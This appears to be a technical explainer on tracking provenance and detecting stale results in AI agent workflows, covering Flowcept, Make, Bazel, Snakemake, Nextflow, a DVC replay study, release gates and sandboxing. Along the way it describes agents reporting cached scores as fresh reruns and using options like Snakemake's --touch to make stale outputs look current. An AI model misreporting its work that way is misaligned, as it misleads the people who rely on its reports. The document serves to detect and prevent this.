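Souza and colleagues implemented PROV-AGENT in Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. Their implementation works with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software.

A developer adds the *decorator* `@flowcept_agent_tool`, a single line of Python, above each tool's function. Flowcept then stores the function's inputs and outputs every time the function runs and links the run to the AI agent. A similar decorator, `@flowcept_task`, is for ordinary functions. For model calls, the developer wraps the object that sends prompts to the model. The wrapper stores the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

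Flowcept creates a record whenever a decorated function runs. The main advantage is that the record doesn't depend on the AI agent logging its own work or describing it accurately. Flowcept records nothing for a function without a decorator, but it can also monitor some databases, file systems and other services without changes to the code.

The decorators alone would not have caught the `metrics.json` error. If the evaluation function takes a file path as its input, the decorator stores the text "model.pt", which is the same before and after retraining. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample Flowcept record from a chemistry workflow. The record contains the input values, the calculated energies, the start and end times, the name of the computer and its processor load, but no content hash. The first version of PROV-AGENT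 also stored only an ID and a name for each AI agent, though its design has room for the versions of models and tools.

A developer could close this gap by having the evaluation function hash the model file as it loads it and return the hash along with the accuracy. Flowcept will then store both as outputs of the same run.

### What the 3D-printing demonstration tested

Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a system that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing to control a metal 3D printer. Sensors collect data as the printer finishes each layer. A physics model predicts how different control decisions would affect the coming layers, and another program scores the predictions. An AI agent then uses GPT-4o to choose a decision. A print can have thousands of layers, and each decision becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can affect many later layers.

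The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished, so the researchers used a workflow that mimics the planned system. They described five queries that the graph can answer:

- Which data and steps led to a given decision?
- What options did the AI agent have at layer 2, and what reasoning did it give for its choice?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
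- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did bad data come from, and what else did it affect?

The demonstration gives good reason to think the graph has the links needed to answer these questions, but it includes no measurements. The researchers did not report how often Flowcept missed a step, whether the graph helped people find errors faster than ordinary logs would, or how much recording slowed the workflow.

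The queries about errors also start after someone has noticed a problem, and none of them checks for outdated inputs. If the decision for layer 5 had used sensor data from layer 4 by mistake, the first query would return the layer 4 data, but someone would still have to compare the layer numbers. The `metrics.json` query makes that comparison in its last step.

Flowcept also lets people ask questions about the record in ordinary English, which a language model translates into code. Souza and colleagues tested this feature with five models on 20 questions, using GPT and Claude to grade the generated code from 0 to 1. With full instructions and a description of the data, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 averaged between 0.91 and 0.97, depending on the grader. The models made more errors on questions about how data and control passed between tasks than on questions about hardware use or where a task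 ran. In a live test on a chemistry workflow, a scientist asked how many atoms the parent molecule had. The system answered 81 instead of 9 because it added up the atoms in all the molecules.

Newer models would presumably do better. But a staleness check depends on following links between tasks, which these models had the most trouble with, and it runs the same query every time. It makes more sense for a developer to write the check once as ordinary code and test it than to have a language model write a new query for each report.

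## Deciding whether a stored result still holds

Make, a tool for compiling software, has checked for stale results for more than 40 years. A developer writes a *makefile* that lists the build steps and the files each step reads and writes. When someone asks for a result, Make uses this list to decide which steps to rerun. Newer build tools and scientific workflow systems do the same with stronger checks, and they can handle evaluating a model as well as compiling a program.

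### Comparing modification times

The evaluation from the running example takes two lines in a makefile:

```
metrics.json: model.pt eval.py test.csv
	python eval.py
```

Here `metrics.json` is the *target*, the files after the colon are its *prerequisites*, and the second line is the command that produces the target. In GNU Make, a widely used version of Make, a target is out of date if it does not exist or is older than any of its prerequisites.

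This rule would have prevented the error. At 11:30, `model.pt` is dated 11:00 and `metrics.json` is dated 10:00, so `make metrics.json` would have rerun the evaluation. The agent went wrong because it opened the file directly, without using a tool that checks whether the file is current.

*Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) points out that Make relies on dates the file system already keeps. This works only if a file's date moves forward whenever the file changes. Backup software can restore a file with its old date, and the copy command `cp -p` also preserves dates. Suppose the agent trained the new model on another machine at 09:30 and copied it over at 11:00 with its date intact. The new `model.pt` would look older than `metrics.json`, so Make would keep the old score.

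Clock errors have the same effect. In *Possible build problems with the "current" gcc*, Buck (2007) explained a warning that a file's date was six minutes in the future. Such warnings appear when the clocks on a computer and its network file server differ, and he expected this to make builds go wrong. NetApp's *NFS file timestamps show future time* describes a 2026 case in which a new file's date was about a tenth of a second ahead of the computer's clock, and Make printed a similar warning.

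A tutorial from the programming site Baeldung sets the date of a compiled program almost a year ahead and then edits the source code. Make prints "Nothing to be done", along with a warning that the build may be incomplete. An agent that overlooked the warning could test the old program and report the result as if it came from the new code.

Timestamps can miss a change even when clocks are accurate. Older file systems record times only to the second, and GNU Make does not rebuild a target that has the same date as its newest prerequisite. If someone edits a file immediately after a build, a later run can "quietly generate incorrect results", as GNU's *Timestamp Resolution and Make* puts it. Agents often issue commands within a second of each other, so they probably run into this more than people do. File systems that record times to the nanosecond mostly solve the problem.

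Dates can also cause needless work. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Snakemake, a workflow system that works much like Make, describe a common problem with the version-control tool Git. When Git updates a file during a checkout, it sets the file's date to the time of the checkout. If someone switches to another branch and back, `eval.py` can end up with a new date but the same contents.

Snakemake's suggested fix is to reset each file's date to that of its last commit, but this can make a stale result look current. If the agent switches to a branch with a different `eval.py`, last committed a week ago, the reset makes the file look older than `metrics.json` even though the evaluation never used that version.

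Make also doesn't normally detect a change to the command itself. If the agent adds `--threshold 0.7` to the second line of the makefile, no prerequisite gets a new date, so Make keeps the old score. Mokhov and colleagues call a tool *self-tracking* if it treats edits to its own steps as changes. Excel is self-tracking, because it recalculates a cell when someone edits its formula, but most of the software build tools they considered are not.

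### Content hashes and cache keys

A tool can avoid dates by hashing the contents of a step's inputs. It combines those hashes with other details of the step to make a *cache key*:

```
key = hash(command, environment variables, platform,
           path and content hash of every input file)
```

Before running a step, the tool computes the key and looks for a stored result under it. If it finds one, the same command has already run on the same inputs. If any item in the list has changed, the key is different and the lookup finds nothing, so the tool runs the step.

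Bazel, a build tool from Google, divides a build into *actions*, each with declared inputs and outputs, a command line and environment variables. VirtusLab's *How Remote Cache Keys Work* explains that a declared tool, such as a compiler, is also an input. Replacing the compiler therefore normally changes the cache key, even if the new compiler has the same name.

Bazel stores the input hashes as a tree that mirrors the folders. When `model.pt` changes from A to B, the change reaches the key in four steps:

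1. The content hash of `model.pt` changes.
2. The record of the folder that contains `model.pt` includes this hash, so the folder's hash changes.
3. The same happens to each folder above it, up to the top of the input tree.
4. The action's record includes the hash of the whole tree, so the key changes.

For results already on the user's machine, Bazel keeps a record of both inputs and outputs. EngFlow's *The Many Caches of Bazel* (2024) describes three hashes that must all match before Bazel skips an action. The first covers the command line and similar details, the second covers certain environment variables, and the third covers the input and output files. If the agent edited the accuracy in `metrics.json` by hand, the third hash would no longer match and Bazel would rerun the evaluation.

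According to Mokhov and colleagues, Nix, which builds and installs software packages, traces a result back to its *terminal inputs*, the files that no earlier step produced, and checks only those. If training were part of the build, the key for `metrics.json` would cover the training script, the training data, `eval.py` and `test.csv`, but not the contents of `model.pt`. This lets Nix determine whether a result is current without having the intermediate files.

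This approach requires *deterministic* steps, which always produce the same output from the same inputs. Training often isn't deterministic, because random numbers and the order of parallel calculations can affect the weights. If the agent forced a second training run with the same script and data, models A and B would have identical terminal inputs, so this check would accept the 0.91 for both. The key for an evaluation should therefore include a hash of the weights themselves.

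The table below applies Make's rule and a content-hash rule to variations on the example. The hash rule covers the command as well as the three input files.

| What happened after the evaluation at 10:00 | Timestamp rule | Hash rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrained `model.pt` at 11:00 | Rerun | Rerun |
| The agent copied in a different model dated 09:30 | Reuse (wrong) | Rerun |
| The agent retrained at 11:00, then copied `metrics.json` over itself via another folder, which gave it a new date | Reuse (wrong) | Rerun |
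| The agent retrained at 11:00, but a fast clock had dated `metrics.json` 12:00 | Reuse (wrong) | Rerun |
| The agent changed the threshold in the command | Reuse (wrong) | Rerun |
| The agent switched Git branches and back, which gave `eval.py` a new date | Rerun (unnecessary) | Reuse |
| The agent edited only the documentation | Reuse | Reuse |

The hash rule is right in all seven cases, but it depends on a complete list of inputs. In the original example, both rules would have reused the old score if nobody had listed `model.pt`.

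### Traces and early cutoff

A cache key is a single hash, so a mismatch doesn't reveal which input changed. A tool that keeps the separate hashes can be more specific. Mokhov and colleagues use the term *verifying trace* for a record of a result's hash together with the hashes of the inputs it came from. The trace for the 10:00 evaluation would be:

```
metrics.json = E
    eval.py  = C
    test.csv = D
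    model.pt = A
```

At 11:30 only the hash of `model.pt` differs, so the tool can tell the agent exactly why the score is stale.

A trace lists only a step's direct inputs, but a build tool can detect changes further back because it brings those inputs up to date first. When someone asks at 11:30 for a chart that the agent drew from the 10:00 scores, the tool starts with `metrics.json`, finds that the model has changed and reruns the evaluation. It then compares the new `metrics.json` with the version in the chart's trace. If they differ, it redraws the chart.

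If the new evaluation produces exactly the same file, the tool can keep the chart. This is called *early cutoff*. When a step reruns and its output hasn't changed, the rerun doesn't trigger later steps. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of a programmer who adds a comment to a source file. The compiler runs again but produces the same object file, so the final program doesn't need rebuilding. Bazel supports early cutoff, while Make and Nix do not.

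Writing the model's hash into `metrics.json` as a simple precaution conflicts with early cutoff. The file then changes after every retraining, even when the accuracy stays at 0.91, so the tool redraws the chart each time. A timestamp in the file has the same effect. Developers can avoid this by keeping the provenance in a separate file. Shake, Mitchell's build tool, also lets them define when two results count as equal.

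A *constructive trace* stores the result along with the hashes, either in full or as a hash used to look up a saved copy. If the agent evaluates model B and then goes back to model A, the tool can retrieve A's score even though `metrics.json` has since been overwritten. Teams can also share these results, so one person's tool can return a score computed on a colleague's machine.

Sharing stored results needs more care when the evaluation involves chance, because identical inputs can produce different scores, such as 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93. In Mokhov and colleagues' model, a build tool may return any of the stored results. This is reasonable for compiled programs that behave alike, but with measured scores, the choice of result affects what the report claims. If the random seed determines the score, it should be part of the key. Otherwise, the report should say which run the score came from or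 summarise all the runs.

Shake saves space by storing build numbers instead of input hashes. For each result, it records the build in which it last ran the step and the build in which the output last changed. A result is out of date if any of its inputs changed in a later build than the one that produced it. Build numbers only go up, so clock errors don't matter. But this method occasionally causes an unnecessary rerun, for example when a file changes and later returns to its original contents.

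Some steps can't list all their inputs in advance. For example, an evaluation script might first read a file that names the test sets to use. Shake lets a step declare these inputs while it runs and adds them to the trace. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) describes a tool that traces which files each command reads and writes, so the inputs don't need to be declared.

### The rules in Snakemake and Nextflow

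Snakemake and Nextflow, two workflow systems for scientific computing, check more than Make does, but by default neither hashes the contents of every input file.

Snakemake's *Command line interface* lists five conditions that can trigger a rerun, all of them on by default:

- An input file has a newer modification time than the output.
- The set of input files has changed.
- The step's parameters have changed.
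- The step's code has changed.
- The software environment has changed.

Before version 7.8.0, Snakemake considered only modification times, according to I2BC's *Getting started with Snakemake*. Users can still choose that behaviour.

For input files smaller than 1 MB, Snakemake also computes a checksum of the contents. If the date is newer but the checksum hasn't changed, it doesn't rerun the step. Most trained models are much larger than 1 MB, so Snakemake would check only the date of `model.pt`. In the case where the agent copied in a different model dated 09:30, Snakemake would probably reuse the old score. Raising the size limit might not help, because the documentation describes the checksum as a way to avoid unnecessary reruns and doesn't mention using it to catch changed files with old dates.

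Nextflow computes a hash for each task. Nextflow's *Caching and resuming* lists what goes into it, including the task's name, inputs, script and software environment, and an ID for the session. When a user starts a run with the `-resume` option, Nextflow reuses a task if it finds the same hash from the earlier session and the task's output files are still there. Without `-resume`, it runs everything again.

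The treatment of input files depends on a setting that Seqera's *cache* documents. Seqera is the company behind Nextflow.

| Cache mode | What Nextflow compares for each input file |
|---|---|
| `true` (the default) | Path, size and modification time |
| `'deep'` | Contents |
| `'lenient'` | Path and size |
| `false` | Nothing, because it always reruns the task |

Nextflow's default mode is safer than Make's rule because it detects any change in an input file's date, even to an earlier one. Replacing `model.pt` with a different model dated 09:30 would cause a rerun, since the previous file had a different date. The main drawback is that Nextflow also reruns a task when an input file's date changes but its contents don't.

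Lenient mode is riskier for machine learning. It exists because some shared file systems report inconsistent dates, which can make Nextflow rerun tasks unnecessarily. But retraining a model usually changes the values of its weights and not their number, so the new file is often exactly the same size as the old one. If the agent overwrites `model.pt` in place, lenient mode can reuse the stored 0.91. Deep mode avoids the problem with dates and would detect the change.

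Putting the training step inside the workflow also helps. Nextflow gives each task its own directory, so a newly trained model would have a new path, and even lenient mode would detect the change. This works only if training writes a new file. Seqera's *Caching and resuming* warns that Nextflow can't resume a task that modifies its own input files, which would include a training script that continues from `model.pt` and then overwrites it.

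Both systems also reduce the risk of reading an old file after a crash. Snakemake deletes a step's previous outputs before it runs the step again. Nextflow starts the new task in its own directory, which doesn't contain the previous output. If the evaluation at 11:15 crashed before writing anything, an agent looking for its `metrics.json` would find no file, though it could still find an old copy in another folder.

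An agent with command-line access can override these protections. Snakemake's `--touch` option updates the dates of output files without running the steps, to "fool future invocations of snakemake". The documentation describes it as a last resort because the files lose their provenance. If the agent used it at 11:30, the old `metrics.json` would appear up to date. `--consider-ancient` tells Snakemake to ignore newer dates on chosen inputs. Both options have legitimate uses, but a report should disclose when either was used, and a cautious team might block `--touch` for agents.

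Snakemake's dry run is more useful for checking a report because it lists the steps that Snakemake would rerun, and why, without running them. If `metrics.json` appears in the list, the score is out of date by Snakemake's criteria. Nextflow can print the parts of each task's hash, so a user can compare two runs to see which part changed.

A matching hash doesn't show that the inputs were the right ones. Nextflow's documentation gives an example of a workflow that combines two streams of files without matching their sample IDs, so it can pair the data for sample 1 with the index for sample 2. A cache would preserve the result of that mistake.

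### Telling the agent whether a result is new

Reusing a result is misleading only if the agent presents it as a new run. If the agent had edited only the documentation at 11:00, a request for an evaluation at 11:30 would return the stored score of 0.91 from 10:00. The agent could rely on that score, but "I reran the evaluation and got 0.91" would be false.

Whether a result is fresh or stored matters especially when a claim depends on repetition. An agent might request the same test five times to see whether it fails at random. If the tool runs the test once and returns the stored pass for the other four requests, the agent may report five passing runs when it has evidence from only one.

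An agent often can't tell from a tool's output whether a result is new or came from a cache. Bazel's shared cache stores the text that each action printed along with the files it produced, so Bazel's documentation warns users not to rely on printed output when they estimate how many results came from the cache. Carpentries Incubator's *How Snakemake plans its jobs* shows that Snakemake prints "Nothing to be done" when it has no work to do. But a run of 40 steps might reuse 38 of them, so the agent needs a label on each step that records whether it was run or reused.

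The tool should return that label as a separate field, so that it doesn't get lost when the agent filters or summarises the text. For the evaluation after the documentation edit, it might return:

```
{
  "status": "reused",
  "accuracy": 0.91,
  "run_id": "eval1",
  "executed_at": "2026-12-01T10:00:40",
  "checked_at": "2026-12-01T11:30:00",
  "inputs": {"model.pt": "A", "eval.py": "C", "test.csv": "D"},
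  "environment": "F"
}
```

If the tool had rerun the evaluation, `status` would be "executed", with a new run ID and time. The agent can use the record to report accurately, for example, "The current model scores 0.91, based on the 10:00 evaluation, whose inputs had not changed as of 11:30."

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends tying a test's verdict to the versions of the artifact and the test, and to the environment in which the test ran. Here, the hashes of `model.pt` and `eval.py` identify the two versions, and F could be the hash of a container image, a packaged copy of the software environment.

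A tool has to keep the original run ID and execution time every time it reuses a result. If it stored the 0.91 again at 11:30 with 11:30 as the execution time, frequent requests could keep the result within an age limit forever. Age limits should count from `executed_at`, because `checked_at` shows only when the tool last compared the inputs.

Existing systems provide some of this information. Nextflow's `log` command lists previous runs and the tasks in each one. DataLad, a data versioning tool, can work alongside Snakemake, writing a separate provenance record for each job that Snakemake selects to run. A developer would still need to connect these records to the tool's response, because an agent that receives only a number has little reason to look them up.

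### Tracking whole files or smaller parts

Most of these tools treat a file as the smallest thing that can change. Whole files are easy to identify and hash, and the tool doesn't need to understand what they contain. But a change anywhere in a file makes every result that lists it as an input look stale. Suppose the evaluation lists `config.yaml`, which contains both the evaluation threshold and the colours for a chart. Changing a colour then makes the 0.91 look stale.

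Some teams track even larger units, such as Git commits or container images. Tying every result to a commit requires only one hash, but then correcting a typo in the documentation invalidates all of them. With container images, updating a plotting library can trigger a rerun of evaluations that never use it.

Smaller units avoid many of these false alarms, which were common in Hsu and colleagues' test repositories, but tracking them requires software that understands the contents. Excel, for example, tracks individual cells and can find most dependencies by reading the formulas. It still recalculates some cells unnecessarily because it counts the cells in both branches of an IF as dependencies, although the result uses only one. Mokhov and colleagues note that Excel can safely mark too many cells for recalculation, but not too few.

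A developer can often get finer tracking from an ordinary file-based tool by adding a small step. In the `config.yaml` example, the step would copy only the evaluation settings into `eval-config.yaml`, and the evaluation would depend on that file instead of `config.yaml`. When a colour changes, the tool reruns the copying step and gets an identical `eval-config.yaml`, so early cutoff lets it keep the score. This only works if the tool compares file contents. Make compares dates, so it would rerun the evaluation because the rewritten file is newer.

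Another option is to split the work. If `test.csv` combines data from ten hospitals, the developer can put each hospital's data in its own file, score the files separately and then calculate the overall accuracy. After correcting one hospital's data, the developer would only need to rescore that file and recalculate the overall accuracy.

Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how long a rerun takes. For a test that takes two seconds, whole-file tracking is usually the better choice because a false alarm wastes so little time. For an evaluation that takes six hours, avoiding one rerun could save more time than the extra steps take. But those steps also create new ways to miss a change. If the copying step leaves out a setting that `eval.py` reads directly from `config.yaml`, a change to that setting will leave `eval-config.yaml` identical, and the tool will reuse a stale score.

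## Changes the record misses, and hermetic execution

A tool that decides whether to reuse a result can compare only the inputs on its list. Suppose `eval.py` imports another file, `cleaning.py`, which tidies the text in `test.csv` before the model reads it. The list for the evaluation contains `model.pt`, `eval.py` and `test.csv`, but not `cleaning.py`. If the agent changes how `cleaning.py` handles punctuation, the three listed files keep their hashes, so the tool returns the old score of 0.91 even though it is stale.

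The three listed files are *declared dependencies*, meaning the step's author or a tool has listed them as able to affect the result. `cleaning.py` is an *undeclared dependency* because it affects the result but is missing from the list.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when it is safe to reuse the result of a check. They call a list of dependencies *sound* if it includes everything that can change the outcome. In simplified notation, D* is the smallest set of inputs that can change the outcome, D is the declared set, and the list is sound if D* ⊆ D. With sound lists, reusing old results leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check, provided that:

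- the system compares every declared input by hash, or has an explicit rule for treating two versions as equal
- each check is deterministic, or applies the same statistical rule to old and new results
- whatever accepts the evidence really does make these comparisons

Matching hashes show that the declared inputs haven't changed. If the list of declared inputs is sound, nothing else can affect the outcome, so a deterministic check would give the same answer again. Otherwise, an unlisted input can change the answer while every hash still matches.

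### A replay of 714 pipelines

DVC (Data Version Control) is a tool that versions data and reuses the results of machine learning pipelines. A developer describes each stage of a pipeline in a file called `dvc.yaml`. The entry for the evaluation might be:

```
stages:
  evaluate:
    cmd: python eval.py
    deps:
      - eval.py
      - model.pt
      - test.csv
    outs:
      - metrics.json
```

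According to DVC's *Running pipelines*, DVC skips a stage if its command, dependencies and parameters haven't changed. Parameters are individual settings, such as a threshold, that a stage reads from a settings file. DVC's guide to `dvc.yaml` says a stage's code "should ideally" read only what the developer has listed, but DVC doesn't enforce this. If `cleaning.py` isn't listed and only that file changes, DVC would keep the old `metrics.json`.

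Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this happens by replaying 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines. In October 2026 they searched for repositories that use DVC, found 3,524 candidates, and kept those with at least two stages, a Python stage they could analyse, and ten or more usable commits. The median pipeline had 4 stages and 23 commits. Many public DVC repositories are course work or personal projects, and companies may declare their dependencies more or less carefully.

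For each commit, the researchers compared the files with those in the previous commit and worked out which stages DVC would rerun. They used their own version of DVC's rule and did not run DVC. If one stage reruns, so does every stage that uses its output.

They then needed a better list to compare with DVC's. A program built this *static reference* by reading each stage's code without running it:

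1. It found the script or notebook in the stage's command.
2. It followed the script's imports to other Python files in the repository, then followed the imports in those files, and so on. The resulting set of files is the stage's *import closure*.
3. It added any configuration files whose names appeared in that code.

The program ignored edits to comments and formatting. It counted a change to a configuration file only if the code mentioned the changed setting by name. When the reference showed that an input had changed but DVC's rule would have kept the old result, the researchers counted a *stale reuse*.

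DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but it reused at least one stale stage in 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4% to 4.5%). This happened at least once in 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%). The cause was undeclared code in 88% of the affected commits and configuration settings in the rest.

Incomplete lists were much more common than stale reuse. In the latest version of each pipeline, 54% of the stages that run a Python script had at least one undeclared code file from the same repository, and 6% of stages didn't even list the script they ran. Most of these gaps are usually harmless, because the undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared one changes too.

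The share of commits that contain a stale result is probably higher than 3.3%. The reference misses files whose paths the code works out as it runs, and data outside the repository. The replay also compares each commit only with the one before it, so it counts a stale result once, when it first appears, even though the result could stay in place for many commits, until somebody changes a declared input.

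On the other hand, many stale reuses don't matter, because a change to an imported file often has no effect on the result. To see how many did matter, the researchers picked 40 cases at random and examined the code:

| What the audit found | Cases |
|---|---|
| An undeclared dependency whose change plausibly altered the output | 14 |
| An undeclared dependency whose change made no difference | 22 |
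| A mistake by the analysis program | 4 |

The harmless changes were mostly new helper functions, logging changes and code tidying. The serious ones included a rewritten system prompt for the language model agents that the pipeline was testing, and a text-cleaning step that somebody had switched back on in an undeclared module, much like the `cleaning.py` example. Multiplying 3.3% by 14/40 gives about 1.2% of commits with a stale reuse that plausibly changed the output. This is a rough estimate because it relies on only 40 cases.

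Of the evaluation results that DVC's rule reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. That evaluation had the highest rate is a problem for anyone who checks agents' claims, because the output of an evaluation stage is usually the evidence itself.

### Better rules for deciding what to rerun

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared DVC's rule with four alternatives. Some of the alternatives also cover environment files, which specify the software libraries a project uses.

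| Rule | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale reuse | Same, counting environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DVC's rule | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| DVC's rule plus imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| DVC's rule plus imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DVC's rule, but rerun everything if a code, configuration or environment file changes that no stage lists | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

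Adding imported code looks well worthwhile, since it removes most of the stale reuse and raises the share of stage runs by less than two percentage points. The more cautious-sounding rule in the last row is no safer by this measure and needs about three times as many runs, because developers often change some file that no stage lists, and each such change makes the whole pipeline run again.

Part of the fall to 0.4% comes from the method, however. The improved rule and the reference use the same analysis of imports, so a file that the analysis can't see is missing from both, and the improved rule's true rate is probably higher. There still seems to be little reason not to adopt the rule, since a program can list the imports automatically.

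Changes to the environment are harder to judge. A new version of a numerical library could affect every stage or none, and you can't tell which by reading the code. The 13.2% therefore includes many changes that made no difference. If an evaluation's score will appear in a report, it seems worth rerunning the evaluation after any change to the environment.

### The Cook County valuation model

One of the 714 pipelines estimates home values in Cook County, Illinois. The county assessor uses the estimates as initial values for property tax. Ecosyste.ms' *ccao-data/model-res-avm*, which reproduces the project's documentation, explains that each stage runs its own R script. The evaluation stage tests the model on sales left out of training and calculates the statistics that assessors use to judge whether valuations are consistent and fair.

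Until August 2024, the pipeline's `dvc.yaml` listed each stage's data and parameters but not its R script. In January 2024, a developer fixed one line of the evaluation script. The line had capped every estimated home value at 1 before calculating the assessors' statistics, because it used R's `pmin`, which takes the smaller of two numbers. The developer replaced it with `pmax`, which takes the larger, so values below 1 are raised to 1.

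The correction was serious, but no declared dependency had changed, so anyone who then ran the pipeline through DVC in the usual way would have got the old statistics back. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla don't show that the assessor's office relied on stale figures, and staff could have avoided the problem by running the script directly.

The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added the scripts to the lists, and 50 of these cases involved the evaluation stage. As expected, it found none in the 141 commits afterwards, because the maintainers had declared the same scripts that the reference was flagging. The more useful evidence is that the maintainers of a real public system noticed the gap themselves and fixed it in the way the study recommends.

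### Why a strict gate doesn't catch this

A *gate* is a check that must pass before a claim, release or completed task goes ahead. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built one for releases of AI systems. It accepts a stored result only if an authorised party signed it, the result was a pass, and it is within its age limit. The policy for that check, the intended use and the recorded hashes of the declared inputs must also match the release.

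They tested this gate and two weaker ones on nine faults and manipulations:

| Gate | What it requires | Problems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the planner | Every check that the planning software scheduled has passed | 1 of 9 |
| Signatures only | Each required check has a signed pass, and the release names the current policy | 3 of 9 |
| Full gate | All the conditions above | 8 of 9 |

Only the full gate stopped two results: a fairness result that belonged to an older dataset and a robustness result that the model's own developers had signed. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so eight out of nine doesn't predict how well the gate would stop real attempts to bypass it. But the comparison does show that a valid signature doesn't prove that a result belongs to the current version.

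All three gates let the remaining problem through. Somebody had changed the cohort definition in a fairness test, but the test's list of dependencies didn't include that definition, so the stored result matched on everything the gate could check. The researchers also ran the gate on the histories of the real pipelines, where it released all 1,237 commits in which the replay had found stale reuse. A stricter gate of this kind wouldn't help, because it would use the same incomplete list.

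### Running the stale stages again

In the audit, people judged whether a change could affect the output. Running the stage before and after the change and comparing the results is a more direct test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla did this for 40 of the stale reuses, choosing only from stages that looked able to run offline with files from the repository. They ran each stage twice on the earlier commit, to check that its output was consistent, and once on the later commit.

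Only three of the 40 gave usable comparisons, and the output changed in just one, a pipeline for predicting which customers will leave. Its settings file appeared in the command, but the developer had declared neither the file nor its settings as dependencies. The commit added 13 features to the file, which changed the training table the stage produced, but DVC would have kept the old table.

The other 37 attempts failed for a variety of reasons:

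- 32 stages didn't run properly. Among other problems, they needed missing files or packages, tried to use the network, or crashed with some other error.
- Four gave different outputs in the two runs on the earlier commit, so there was nothing stable to compare with.
- One ran on the earlier commit but crashed on the later one. Reusing its result would have hidden the fact that the stage no longer worked.

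Three comparisons are too few to show how often stale reuse changes a result. The failures are more informative, because a stage with a complete list would run on a fresh copy of the project. A missing file or package is therefore a gap in the list.

### Hermetic execution

One remedy is *hermetic execution*, which means running a step so that it can read only its declared inputs. If the agent ran the evaluation this way, Python would fail to find `cleaning.py` and stop with an error. The agent would have to add the file to the list before it could get a score. It would therefore discover the omission on the first run instead of weeks later, when somebody edits the file.

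The build tool Nx applies the same idea to software projects. Nx's *Task Sandboxing* explains that the tool treats reading an undeclared file as a violation because such reads can cause it to reuse stale results.

Build tools enforce the list with a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running a program. The documentation from Bazel describes how its basic sandbox works:

1. Bazel creates a temporary folder containing links to the declared inputs.
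2. It runs the command in that folder.
3. It moves the declared outputs to their normal location and deletes the folder.

On Linux, a stronger version also uses operating system features to isolate the command. The command can't see other running programs or change files outside the sandbox, and the user can block network access.

Neither version hides the rest of the disk, so a script can still read `/home/agent/project/cleaning.py` by its full path. Also, when Python starts a script through a link, it follows the link and looks for modules in the original file's folder. Running `eval.py` in this kind of sandbox could therefore import `cleaning.py` even if nobody declared it.

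Agents are especially likely to run into another problem, because they often work inside Docker containers, where Bazel's stronger Linux sandbox doesn't normally work. By default, Bazel continues the build with a weaker sandbox, or with none if the weaker one doesn't work either. A user can prevent this by requesting the `linux-sandbox` strategy by name, which makes the build fail if that sandbox isn't available.

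Nix is stricter. On Linux, it normally lets each build access only its declared inputs and a few basic system files. It also blocks network access, except for steps that download something. For those, the developer specifies the expected hash in advance, and Nix rejects any download that doesn't match.

Projects that use a sandbox still depend on undeclared software. Zheng, Adams and Hassan recorded about 150 million file operations while building 70 open-source projects with Bazel (*On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, 2024). None of the builds was fully hermetic. The median project used 21 libraries and 9 tools from the host computer that Bazel didn't manage. Many were everyday Linux programs such as `tar` and `grep`.

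Default settings seem to explain much of this. Bazel's standard Python rules used whatever version was installed on the computer, and only one of the 13 projects using them had changed that setting. The Go rules supplied their own copy of the Go tools, and only one of 24 projects had switched to the computer's copy. So a team that wants its agents to run hermetic evaluations should build the right settings into a template rather than rely on each agent or developer to find them.

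Zheng and colleagues measured what the builds used, not whether any result was wrong. But undeclared software can change without warning. On its standard Ubuntu machines, GitHub updated the libraries these projects used directly a median of 9 or 11 times over three years, depending on the Ubuntu version. The median was two for libraries the projects used only because other packages needed them. An agent that repeats an evaluation on such machines could get a different score even if nobody on its team changed anything.

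A sandbox that controls files also leaves other inputs untouched:

| Input | How it could change the 0.91 | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | `eval.py` keeps only the last 30 days of data | Pass the date to the script as an argument |
| Network | `eval.py` downloads the latest test set | Block the network, or check the download against a known hash |
| Hardware | A different graphics card rounds some calculations differently | Record the type of card and treat a change as a reason to rerun |
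| Remote service | A provider updates the model that grades the answers | Request a fixed version, and set an age limit or rerun every time |

Passing the date or the type of hardware as an argument makes it part of the command, and therefore of the cache key. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* recommends this for hardware details that a compiler would otherwise detect automatically. If a stage depends on a remote service, DVC's `always_changed` setting can make it run every time. An evaluation that needs an outside model to grade answers can't block the network, so it can't be fully hermetic.

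### Tracing what a step reads

*Dependency tracing* lets a step read any file and records which files it opened. Rattle, the tracing tool from *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, stores a hash of every file that a command reads or writes and skips a repeated command if all the hashes still match. A trace of `python eval.py` would include `cleaning.py` automatically.

This is a sound basis for reuse if the command is deterministic and depends only on the contents of the files it opened. If the first file is unchanged, the command will open the same second file, and so on. It will read something new only if one of the recorded files has changed or someone has created a new file.

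Rattle's developers compared it with Make on 35 successive commits to the text editor Vim. One commit changed a file that every compiled part of Vim uses indirectly, but Vim's makefile didn't list that dependency, so Make didn't rebuild those parts, but Rattle did. The omission doesn't seem to have broken that version of Vim, which the developers attributed to luck. *LaForge* (2021) describes a later tool that also traces commands, so developers don't have to declare dependencies.

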